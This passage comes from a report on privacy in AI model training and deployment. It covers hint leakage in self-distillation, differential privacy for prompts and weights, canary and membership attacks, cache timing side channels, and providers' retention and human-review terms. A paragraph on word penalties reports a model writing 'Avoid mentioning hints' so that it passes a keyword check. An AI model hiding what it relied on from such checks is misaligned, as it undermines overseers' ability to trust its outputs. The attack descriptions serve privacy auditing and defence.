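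The content of a hint still mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a polished solution or a list of steps with one from a different problem, accuracy fell by about two points. The effect also depended on the model and on the student's attempts. In SmolLM3-3B, giving the complete reasoning as a hint added two points over giving no hint after 50 training steps, but by step 100 the model scored below its starting point with or without the hint. When the students practised on long chains of reasoning instead of short answers, both models lost accuracy with the same hints.

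For privacy, this suggests first training a student with no hint, to see how much is left to gain. Hints may look less useful in mathematics than they would be elsewhere, though, because a model can often solve a maths problem by itself but can't work out a patient's new dose.

The condition that gives the teacher another problem's answer could also test for leakage. It attaches a known false answer to each training problem, which no student could reach by solving the problem. A researcher could give the trained student the same problems again, count how often it produces the attached false answers, and compare that with how often a student whose teacher saw different false answers produces them. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy instead.

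The hints in the shop experiment give a better idea of the effect of removing personal details. With ordinary OPSD plus a reward, Penaloza and colleagues usually got the best results from the most informative hints, which included names and other arguments. But for Qwen3-8B on the shop task, these hints did worst. In the version of π-Distill that trains only the student, hints with only the function names consistently worked best on that task, probably because they changed the teacher's behaviour least, which made it easier to imitate. The equivalent for the clinic would be a hint such as "look up the dose, explain the change, quote the code" that leaves out the dose and the code.

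The teacher can also see feedback on the student's own attempt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher sees, for example, the error message from a program the student wrote. Feedback can reveal very little, as with "the code is missing", which contains no digits. But a carelessly written checking program might report "expected 4071, found 5512", which contains the secret just as the record does.

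### Penalizing the words

The simplest way to discourage a model from appealing to absent information is to penalize it for doing so. Penaloza and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward each time one of their keywords appeared. This slightly lowered the share of flagged training runs and did not noticeably change how well the models did their tasks.

A word penalty cannot protect a code, because the code isn't on the list of words. The penalty may also hide a warning sign of leakage. In one run that Penaloza and colleagues show, a model planning a trip to Wisconsin writes the reminder "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically", and its plan contains none of the keywords. A model that never mentioned the hints would pass the test whether or not its weights contained them.

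### Letting the reward set the direction

RLSD, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, changes how the hint enters the update. The student writes several answers, and a check of each answer decides whether its advantage *A* is positive or negative, as in GRPO. The teacher only adjusts how much credit or blame each token gets:

credit = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × w]

Here *w* is p_T / p_S for a good answer and p_S / p_T for a bad one, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. If the hint makes a token more likely, the token gets more credit in a good answer and less blame in a bad one. In the experiments, λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps. The hint can therefore change a token's credit by at most 10%, and after step 50 the method is plain GRPO.

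Yang and colleagues conclude that there is "no mathematical pathway" by which the hint can influence the direction of the updates. This is true of the sign of each token's credit in a single answer, but not of the average over many answers. Suppose the student has again reached "please quote", with a probability of 0.1 for each digit against the teacher's 0.999 for the 4. Suppose also that the check looks only at the letter's tone, so that half of the letters have an advantage of 1 and half of −1, whichever digit they contain. At the start of training, the credits are:

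| The student writes | Credit in a good letter | Credit in a bad letter | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Any other digit | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

On average, training makes the 4 more likely and every other digit less likely. The check contains no information about the code, so only the hint can have caused this.

The average push on the logit of the 4 is only 0.018, compared with 0.899 when OPSD matches all of the teacher's probabilities, and it disappears by step 50. RLSD should therefore store much less of a random code than OPSD, but the proof doesn't show that it stores nothing. The experiments with RLSD measure its accuracy but not how much of a hint one could recover. RLSD's teacher also had only the final answer, whereas OPSD's had a full solution, so the different hint could explain part of RLSD's advantage.

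### Softening the teacher

Other researchers keep the teacher's probabilities as the target but weaken the influence of the hint. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, move the target towards the student wherever the two disagree strongly, on the assumption that strong disagreement comes from the hint. The target for each token is proportional to

p_T^(1 − α) × p_S^α

where α grows with the disagreement, up to a limit of 0.15.

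Li and colleagues prove that the method reduces the "leakage rate", which they define as the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities. The method multiplies this rate by (1 − α)², a reduction of 28% when α is at its limit. The leakage rate measures how strongly the hint affects the target, but it doesn't measure what the student's weights retain after many steps.

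With α at 0.15, the target's probability for the 4 in the clinic's code falls only from 99.9% to 99.6%, and the gradient at that position shrinks by 15%. The student still learns to write the 4 almost every time.

DemoPSD seems to make training more robust. On science questions in four subjects, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.1% after training with DemoPSD, 63.4% with SDPO and 60.5% with GRPO. The gap between DemoPSD and SDPO was larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from outside the training data, where the averages were 54.4% and 46.5%. In chemistry, the SDPO model's score fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training.

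Li and colleagues treat the GPQA result as a proxy for reduced leakage. But the hints in this experiment were correct answers that the model had written during training, so the teacher had no outside secret to pass on. The result is a good reason to expect better answers to unfamiliar questions, but it gives little evidence of whether a secret such as a patient's code would leak.

*MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) changes the teacher's input. It makes several copies of one worked solution, hides different passages in each, and uses the average of the resulting predictions as the target. It also gives less weight to positions where this average is unreliable, and adjusts which passages to hide during training. Hiding about 30% of the passages worked best.

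The averages over three maths competitions were:

| Model | Before training | OPSD | RLSD | MASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0% | 41.2% | 44.9% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3% | 63.1% | 65.6% | 68.1% |

The lead over RLSD is only one or two problems out of 90, but it appears in all four models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* warns that scores on such short competitions vary a lot from run to run. On Qwen3-4B, OPSD peaked early and then declined, while RLSD and MASS kept improving. This pattern agrees with what Yang and colleagues saw. OPSD also lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA score from 57.7% to 54.8%, whereas MASS raised it slightly to 58.3%.

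Liu and colleagues tested whether their averaged teacher relied less on its hint by measuring how strongly it favoured the solution it had read over a different correct solution. The gap shrank with several masked copies. This comparison is useful for mathematics, where a problem can often be solved in many ways, but it can't be made for a pharmacy code, which has no correct alternative.

If each passage has a 30% chance of being hidden, about 70% of the copies still show Mrs Lind's code. The averaged teacher then gives the 4 a probability of about 73%, far above the student's 10%. If the code appears in two passages of the record, both are hidden in only 9% of the copies. Random masking suits a developer who doesn't know which parts of a hint cause trouble. A clinic that knows where the codes are can hide them in every copy, so the teacher can't pass them on.

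## Formal privacy guarantees for context data and for weights

The clinic can hide a code only if it knows where the code is. Differential privacy works without that knowledge because it adds noise to limit how much any whole record can affect what the clinic releases. The noise is random, so the guarantee is about probabilities.

### The definition

Let D be a set of records and D′ the same set with one record changed. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

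P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Suppose S contains every output that would convince an insurer that Mrs Lind is a patient, and the chance of such an output is 1% without her record. If δ is negligible, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 1.1% when epsilon is 0.1, and 2.7% when epsilon is 1. When epsilon is 8, a common value in work on language models, the definition allows the chance to rise to 99.97%.

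The other number, δ, allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise released nothing, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero. So δ should be well below one divided by the number of records.

Researchers also differ on what counts as changing a record. Some count adding or removing one, while others count replacing one with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an epsilon of 8 under the first convention can mean 16 under the second.

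The definition limits what the answers reveal when M answers questions with records in the context, and what the finished weights reveal when M is a training run. The guarantee also covers anything someone later computes from the output without going back to the records, a property called post-processing. An attacker can therefore question a privately trained model any number of times without weakening the guarantee. But the training guarantee doesn't cover a new record that a nurse puts into that model's context, and noisy answers don't protect the context from an attacker who can read the prompt.

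### Voting with noise

Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, set out what has become the standard method for context data:

1. Split the private records into groups that don't overlap.
2. Put each group into its own prompt with the question, and run the model once per prompt.
3. Count the answers.
4. Add random noise to each count, and release only the answer with the highest noisy count.

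Suppose the clinic uses old messages, labelled urgent or routine, to sort a new one. It makes 20 groups, of which 14 vote "urgent" and 6 "routine". Mrs Lind's message is in only one group, so changing it can change only one vote, for example from 14–6 to 13–7. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, scaled to give an epsilon of ε, the chance of releasing "urgent" is

e^(14ε/2) / [e^(14ε/2) + e^(6ε/2)]

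At an epsilon of 1 this is 98.2%, and changing one vote lowers it to 95.3%. The chance of "routine" rises from 1.8% to 4.7%, a factor of 2.64, just within the limit of e (about 2.72). Wu and colleagues used Gaussian noise instead, which needs a δ above zero, but the privacy loss adds up more slowly over many questions.

The method works for information that many records share. It can't write Mrs Lind's letter, because only one of the 20 prompts contains her code and the answers from the other 19 would outvote it. No adjustment can fix this, since a method that reliably output her code would break the privacy guarantee. To write her letter, the clinic has to use an ordinary prompt and control who reads the result.

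### What repeated questions cost

Each answer reveals a little more about the same records. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for tracking this, the epsilons add up. If the clinic answers 100 questions at an epsilon of 1 each, the total is 100. The definition then allows a factor of e^100, a number with 44 digits. To keep the total at 1, the clinic would have to answer each question at an epsilon of 0.01, and the vote of 14 to 6 would produce "urgent" only 51% of the time.

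More records help because they allow more groups to vote. If 2,000 groups voted 1,400 to 600 for "urgent", the chance of answering "urgent" at an epsilon of 0.01 would again be 98.2%, but each question would take 2,000 runs of the model.

Random sampling reduces the privacy loss. Suppose the clinic has 8,000 labelled messages and draws 80 at random for each question, enough for 20 groups of four. Mrs Lind's message then has a 1% chance of being in any given draw. By a standard theorem, the epsilon per question falls from 1 to ln[1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)], or about 0.017, and the total for 100 questions falls from 100 to about 1.7. The draw has to be random, so this reduction doesn't apply to a service that looks up the most similar messages for each question.

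Wu and colleagues combined sampling with a tighter way of adding up privacy loss to answer 10,000 questions within a single total epsilon. They used GPT-3 Babbage, a small, old model, with ten groups of four examples per question. When classifying news by topic, accuracy was 52.6% without examples, 75.5% at a total epsilon of 1 and 81.9% at 8. An unprotected prompt with four examples reached 68.8%, so combining several prompts helped more than the noise hurt. When classifying questions by type, the private method barely beat using no examples, but unprotected examples didn't help much either.

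Longer answers are harder to protect, because two prompts will almost never produce the same letter word for word. The clinic could hold a vote on every token, but a letter of 100 tokens would weaken the privacy guarantee as much as answering 100 questions. Wu and colleagues instead counted how many of the answers contained each word, chose the most common words privately, and had the model write a new answer from them. On summaries of chats, their best version scored 40.0 at an epsilon of 1 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 35.3 without examples and 43.3 with unprotected examples.

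### Paying once for private examples

A clinic can avoid further privacy loss with each question by generating artificial examples once and reusing them. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (Tang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) proposes writing each example one token at a time. For each token, the program draws some private records with the desired label, splits them into groups and obtains the model's next-token probabilities for each group. It combines these probabilities, adds noise, chooses a token and repeats. It can also limit the choice to tokens that the model finds likely without any private records, which reduces the chance that noise leads to an unsuitable token.

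The post-processing property means the clinic can put the finished example into a million prompts without further loss of privacy. An artificial message might show what an urgent complaint looks like, but it is unlikely to contain anyone's code, because the digits would differ from group to group.

The privacy loss from writing the example grows with its length. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that this loss becomes too large for images, which models typically process as hundreds of tokens each. It proposes adding the noise to the model's activations, so that the privacy loss depends on the number of noisy operations, not the number of tokens.

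### Using public text and full probabilities

In *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) answer every question separately but use public text to limit the damage from noise. They collect answers from 100 prompts with private examples and 100 with public ones, and group the answers by meaning with a noisy clustering method. They then replace the centre of each cluster with the nearest answer from a public prompt, and let the model choose a final answer from the largest clusters.

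On patients' questions to doctors, a model acting as judge scored these answers 2.82 out of 5 at an epsilon of 1. An unprotected prompt with four private examples scored 2.86, and a prompt with four public examples scored 2.75. It is hard to tell how much the private records contributed, because the private method also used public examples from the same website as the private ones, while the public examples behind the 2.75 came from a different website. Joo and colleagues report no result for the same-website public examples alone. Their δ was also rather large at 0.000256, for 2,600 private records. That δ alone would allow a procedure that published each record with probability 0.000256, which would expose at least one record about half the time, although their method does not do this.

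*Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) replaces votes with probabilities. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.6 with one prompt and 0.7 with another. Counting votes gives 2 to 0, as if both predictions were certain. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities keeps the uncertainty, giving −0.87 for "urgent" and −2.12 for "routine". The method runs the model once per example, limits how low any single log-probability can go, adds the log-probabilities for each answer, and picks an answer at random, favouring those with higher totals.

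They compared the methods using Qwen3-4B, with an epsilon of 4 for every protected method:

| Method | Private records | News topics | Encyclopedia entries | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Artificial examples | about 100,000 | 79.8% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| Noisy votes | 8 | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Noisy votes | 25 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| Noisy log-probabilities | 8 | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
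| Noisy log-probabilities | 25 | 87.0% | 88.0% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary prompt, no protection | 25 | 87.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

With only eight voters, the noise often outweighed the votes, and on two tasks the model would have done better without any examples. Using probabilities instead of votes largely solved this problem. The rows differ in what an epsilon of 4 covers. For artificial examples it covers all future questions, while for log-probabilities it covers a single response. With log-probabilities, asking 100 questions about the same eight records would therefore bring the total epsilon to 400 under basic composition.

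The model could also do much of this work without examples. In another test, Romijnders and colleagues gave a vision-language model images with made-up names, so that it had to learn the names from the context. With four examples and an epsilon of 1, it chose the right name from five options 35.1% of the time, compared with 89.0% without protection. With 20 examples, accuracy with protection rose to 78.7%. Privacy protection seems to reduce accuracy most when the model has to learn everything from a few records.

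### Auditing with planted secrets

A proof of privacy can be correct while the program that is supposed to follow it has a bug. In *ContextLeak*, a study from December 2025, Choi, Cao and colleagues test private methods from the outside. They toss a coin to decide whether to replace one private example with a canary, such as a random string paired with a rare label. Then they ask a question designed to reveal it, for instance by submitting the string and requesting its label. From the output, the auditor guesses whether the canary was there. Over many repetitions, the rates of correct detections and false alarms give a lower limit on the true epsilon:

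measured epsilon = the larger of ln(detections / false alarms) and ln[(1 − false alarms) / (1 − detections)]

If the auditor detects the canary 60% of the time with a false alarm rate of 10%, the measured epsilon is ln 6, or about 1.8. A program that claimed an epsilon of 1 would fail this audit, ignoring sampling error and a small allowance for δ.

The canary attack worked on every defence that lacked a mathematical privacy guarantee. The strongest of these defences used GPT-5 to read each reply and block private information. This stopped an attacker who asked the model to print its prompt, but the canary attack still reliably detected the planted example. The attack needs only a harmless-looking label in the reply, so GPT-5 had no private text to block.

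For noisy voting, the measured leakage rose with the guaranteed epsilon, as expected. But at high epsilon values it levelled off well below the guarantee, even without noise. Choi and colleagues traced this to the voting itself. With a single group, their audit came close to the theoretical value, but with more groups the canary's one vote became harder to detect. The clinic shouldn't rely on this extra protection, because another attack might get around it.

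In the study's tests of voting, accuracy rose quickly up to a measured epsilon of about 0.4 and then stayed flat, so voting gained most of what it could at a fairly low level of leakage. That is milder than the study's summary, which says that existing methods either leak completely or severely damage performance. The summary better fits a method for longer texts that averages the meanings of several answers, since the quality of its output hardly improved as the privacy protection was loosened. The auditors also looked at the combined result before the last processing step, so an outsider who sees only the final reply would have a harder job.

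### Clipping and noise during training

To protect the weights, developers usually train with DP-SGD, a private version of gradient descent. Each step works as follows.

1. Choose records at random, each with the same small probability.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately. If it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
3. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of σ × C for every weight.
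4. Divide by the expected number of records and update the weights.

In the model with a single weight, a record containing a 4 produced a slope of −2 and one containing a 1 produced −0.5, so the update revealed the number. Clipping with C = 0.5 makes both records contribute −0.5, so the update no longer distinguishes them. It can still reveal whether a record was present, because an absent record contributes zero. The noise is meant to hide this difference.

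The model can still learn patterns that many records share, because those records push the weights in the same direction. If 100 letters explain a change of dose gently, their clipped gradients add up and can stand out from the noise. The push towards 4071 comes only from Mrs Lind's letters, so the noise can hide it.

The privacy loss adds up over all training steps and stops growing when training ends. The total depends on the sampling probability, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps, but not on the clipping norm C, because the noise is scaled in proportion to C.

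### Private reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning complicates the second step, because the model writes several answers to each prompt. Clipping the gradients of eight answers separately would let one prompt contribute up to 8C. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) first combine the gradients of all the answers to a prompt and then clip the result once, so a prompt contributes at most C however many answers the model writes. They describe this as the first such guarantee for RLVR.

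The proof requires that no prompt affect another prompt's gradient before clipping. GRPO meets this condition because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A variant that normalized rewards across the whole batch would violate the condition, because removing Mrs Lind's record would also change the contributions of other patients' records.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 7,000 problems per task, at an epsilon of 8. A control model went through the same noisy training with every advantage set to zero, and another learned from reference answers with DP-SGD:

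| Task | Before training | Control without rewards | Private fine-tuning on reference answers | Private reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 49.1% | 48.9% | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| School maths | 70.7% | 71.1% | 70.2% | 74.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 66.7% | 67.2% | 71.7% | 71.5% |

The gains from private training are small, but ordinary GRPO did only slightly better on the maths tasks, gaining 3.0 points on competition maths and 4.0 on school maths. On the common-sense questions, where the model had more to learn, training without noise gained 10.5 points and private training only 4.7. About half of private training's gain on competition maths came from writing answers in the required format, since the gain fell from 2.5 to 1.3 points when the scoring program also accepted other formats.

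Fine-tuning on reference answers worked only when the answers were four tokens long. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in a long worked solution, most of the limited gradient goes to the derivation rather than the final answer. If they are right, a clinic that fine-tunes on whole letters may have the same problem, and training with a reward for good letters might work better at the same epsilon.

On competition maths, lowering epsilon from 8 to 1 reduced the score by only about 0.6 points, so a clinic with a similar task would have little reason to accept the weaker privacy guarantee of 8. The stated epsilon doesn't include the privacy loss from the trial runs that the researchers used to choose their settings. They have not yet tested the private model with an attack such as DIBA, so it is unclear how much leakage the method removes in practice.

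### The same epsilon with different measured leakage

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that developers would describe as equally private. They adapted Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data is public, by training all its weights, its last layer, a LoRA adapter or a prefix (vectors placed before the text). Their strongest membership attack compares the target model with a reference model trained in the same way on different records.

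The table shows the average AUROC, for text that was unlike the pretraining data and for text that resembled or overlapped with it:

| What the training changed | Unlike, epsilon 8 | Unlike, epsilon 0.1 | Similar, epsilon 8 | Similar, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

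The attack was almost perfect without noise, averaging 0.98 and 1.00. It still often succeeded at an epsilon of 8, though its success varied widely between methods. LoRA was consistently among the safer methods. Text that only resembled the pretraining data leaked about as much as text that was in it.

Some of the figures for an epsilon of 0.1 are too high to reflect membership alone. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two texts goes into the training data, and an attacker has to guess which. At an epsilon of 0.1, the attacker can be right at most about 55% of the time (e^0.2 / (1 + e^0.2)), even if swapping the texts counts as two changes. The AUROC averages this success rate over many pairs, so it should stay near or below 0.55. Training all the weights on computer code gave an AUROC of 0.80. Either the program did not deliver the promised privacy, or something else helped the attack.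 For example, the members and non-members may have differed in other ways, and Marek and colleagues reported the attack settings that worked best. The last-layer figure for similar text is also suspicious because it did not fall when epsilon did.

The ranking of methods is therefore less certain than it looks. A weaker attack, which used only the public Pythia model for comparison, averaged 0.51 on dissimilar text and 0.55 on similar text at an epsilon of 8. Still, an epsilon of 8 doesn't guarantee safety against a well-equipped attacker, and the clinic should test the particular method it uses. For canaries at an epsilon of 0.1, Marek and colleagues found an exposure of around 1.44, which is close to what guessing would give.

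### Few questions or many

Noisy voting usually takes less work for a few questions. It needs no training, and the clinic can remove a record by leaving it out of the next draw. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) recommends protecting single predictions when each user asks few questions and users don't share their answers. If they do share, the clinic has to count everyone's questions together.

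According to *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), the number of records the known methods need grows with the square root of the number of questions. To answer 100 times as many questions, the clinic would need about ten times as many records. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) proves that a service that answers unlimited questions from a fixed set of records needs as many records as private training does. This is because someone could ask it enough questions to build a model from the answers, and that model would also be private, since post-processing preserves privacy.

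Private training uses a lot of the privacy budget at the start but none per question afterwards. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) found in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* that, in a wide range of settings, it worked better than methods that protect each prediction, though they tested older machine learning models. A privately trained model also needs less computation to answer questions. It answers 10,000 questions in 10,000 runs, while a method that splits the data into 20 groups and runs the model once per group needs 200,000.

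Artificial examples also incur a privacy loss only once, and they don't require access to the weights. They are a sensible first choice for a clinic that expects many simple questions, such as whether a message is urgent. Teaching a model to write good letters probably takes more than a few examples, so if the clinic has thousands of letters, private training is the more natural option.

### Facts that appear in many records

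All these guarantees protect one record at a time. If Mrs Lind has ten letters in the training data and each letter counts as a record, an epsilon of 1 per letter means an epsilon of 10 for her. The clinic can fix this by treating everything about one patient as a single record. All her letters then go into the same group for voting, and the program clips their combined gradient during training.

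This doesn't help when a secret appears in different people's records. Suppose many patients' records mention that their doctor, Dr Holm, is away for cancer treatment. Somebody asks the clinic's model whether Dr Holm is ill, and 14 of 20 groups vote yes. At an epsilon of 1, noisy voting releases "yes" 98.2% of the time. Private training could learn the same fact, because many records push the weights in the same direction. The guarantee holds because no single patient's record made much difference, but Dr Holm's illness is no longer private. To protect it, the clinic would have to treat all the records that mention Dr Holm as a single record, or remove the fact from all of them.

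The guarantees also cover only the records that went through the noisy procedure. *Private Everlasting Prediction* points out that the usual definition doesn't protect the questions users ask, which matters if the service learns from them, as it does in the paper's own method. Private fine-tuning also doesn't remove what the model had already memorized. Marek and colleagues found that Pythia could still reproduce most of its memorized pretraining passages afterwards. If Mrs Lind's record was in the pretraining data, the clinic's epsilon doesn't cover that copy.

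## Which privacy claims the separation supports

Most patients have to decide how much to trust a sentence in a privacy notice, without ever seeing an epsilon value. Four such sentences are common, and all depend on the difference between context and weights.

### "We do not train on your data, so the model cannot reveal it"

This sentence joins a promise about training to a conclusion about what the model can do. If a provider says it to the clinic, the conclusion needs three premises:

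1. *No exceptions.* No clause in the terms lets Mrs Lind's record into training after all.
2. *No other source.* The training data doesn't contain her record from somewhere else, such as a stolen file that somebody posted online.
3. *No output leaks.* The model doesn't reveal the record to the wrong person while the record is in its context.

A promise not to train on private information in a model's context can, at best, keep that information out of the weights. A provider could keep this promise and the model could still leak the information in its output, because such leaks don't require training. The models that Fairoze and colleagues attacked had fixed weights, and some still revealed four-digit secrets.

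On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI trains on conversations until the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone", and the exceptions to that setting are hard to find. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, voice mode has a separate control, and so does the extra context that the coding agent Codex takes from a user's working environment. In sessions of Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, OpenAI may train on a personal account's content even with the main setting off. For people who use ChatGPT without signing in, the choice applies to one browser, so a nurse who uses three shared computers has to opt out on each one. Giving a response a thumbs-up still allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation.

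OpenAI and Anthropic apply the opposite default to business customers, and OpenAI does the same for its education and healthcare workspaces. Under Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), Google could use free-tier prompts to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them, but it did not use paid-tier prompts this way. A developer who tests an idea for the clinic with real records on a free tier may therefore have let the provider use and read those records before anyone signs a contract.

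To support the promise, a provider would have to show an auditor where each training set came from and how its software removes the accounts that opted out. Questioning the finished model is a poor substitute, because even markers planted in 1% of the training data gave Chen and colleagues only a moderate signal, and one clinic's records would be a far smaller share. The conclusion needs separate tests in which an auditor puts invented secrets into the context and measures how much of them an outsider can recover from the replies.

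### "Context data is gone when the session ends"

This is roughly true of the model's own computation. But a commercial service makes other copies of what it processes, and the claim is true only if all of those disappear too. Suppose the nurse has her letter and closes the window.

The keys and values that the model computed from Mrs Lind's record may still exist. Many services keep them for a while so that later requests with the same opening run faster. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that handled the request. It lists this as a limit of Zero Data Retention, an option for approved API customers under which it otherwise keeps no prompts or answers from eligible requests.

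If customers share a cache, it can reveal to one customer what another has sent. Suppose a service normally takes 0.9 seconds to start a reply, but only 0.4 seconds when the opening of the prompt is already in the cache. Someone who guesses at a prompt, sends it, and sees the reply start after 0.4 seconds can infer that somebody else recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial services for such differences. It detected caching in eight, and in seven of these one user's prompt sped up the reply to another user. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

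The attacker has to reproduce the beginning of the prompt exactly, which protects a long private record fairly well. A standard form is easier to guess, because someone who knows everything on it except the diagnosis could try the twenty most likely diagnoses.

The prompt and the answer also go into logs. The table gives the main terms, as stated by OpenAI, Anthropic and, for API customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*:

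| Service | Training by default | Ordinary retention |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Yes | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | No | Logs for up to 30 days, some other items until the customer deletes them |
| Claude, personal plans | Only if the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; training copies for up to five years |
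| Claude API | No | Up to 30 days, but at least 30 for the strongest models |

For ChatGPT's business plans, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lets qualifying organizations set the period themselves.

OpenAI keeps uploaded files, saved conversations, search indexes and records of fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. It may do so even for a customer with Zero Data Retention, because that option doesn't cover the features that create this data. The option also doesn't cover other companies' servers, so if the clinic's assistant calls an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own rules to whatever it receives.

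Providers now have a safety reason to keep more data, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, somebody might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Under *Covered Models*, Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days by default. Some eligible customers can still use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic describes this arrangement as temporary. It plans to let customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage instead.

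By default, nobody at Anthropic can read these stored conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. This promise is more useful than "the data is gone" because an auditor could inspect the log.

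OpenAI has tried to detect misuse without the central store. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes software that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow warning signal. Either the customer keeps the text on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. But OpenAI's API terms allow it to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. A clinic that arranged zero retention last year should check that it still applies to the model it uses now.

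Memory features make another copy of private information. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's guide, that these features typically save notes in searchable storage. The law may therefore treat the notes much like any other database of personal information and give people rights to see, correct and delete what is stored about them.

The notes can also contain things the user never said. In one of Loomba and Leong's examples, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who likes sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. In a clinic, a false note about a patient's allergy could be dangerous. California's privacy law treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information, so deleting the conversation but keeping those inferences would leave personal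 information in the system.

OpenAI has separate settings for memory and training, so turning off memory does not turn off training. OpenAI does not create memories from temporary chats or train on them, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and the account's training setting applies.

### People who read the chats

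Other people may read the conversation as well. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

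Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that reviewers can see a summary of the user's saved memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Removing a name from the conversation does little to hide who the user is if the summary describes, for example, a nurse at a small clinic in a particular town.

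A model named Privacy Filter removes the personal information. OpenAI says it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. A four-digit pharmacy code is one such identifier, because nothing about "4071" marks it as private. If the filter removed the code from a prompt but missed it in the reply, training on the pair would be as risky as training on any other partly redacted text.

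OpenAI says its staff and contractors may read content on personal plans for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who allow training, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini app users that humans review some saved chats. Under its 2025 terms, Google kept the reviewed chats separately from the user's account for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals.

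In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of them without users' consent. OpenAI's answers to Cox's reporting, though not a reply to the lawsuit, give some idea of its position on the practice. It described its attempts to remove personal information and, after the article appeared, pointed to a help page.

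OpenAI says on its current help page about consumer data that outside service providers may read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It also advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. This partly discloses the practice, but one of the people working with the prompts told Cox that they did not think users knew about it.

European law may require OpenAI to do more than publish a help page. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that when an organization collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, whether or not the recipient could identify them. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to inform users even if no contractor could tell who they were. Constantin is a reporter, and the case did not involve OpenAI, but the conclusion follows naturally from the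 rule.

### When deletion has to wait

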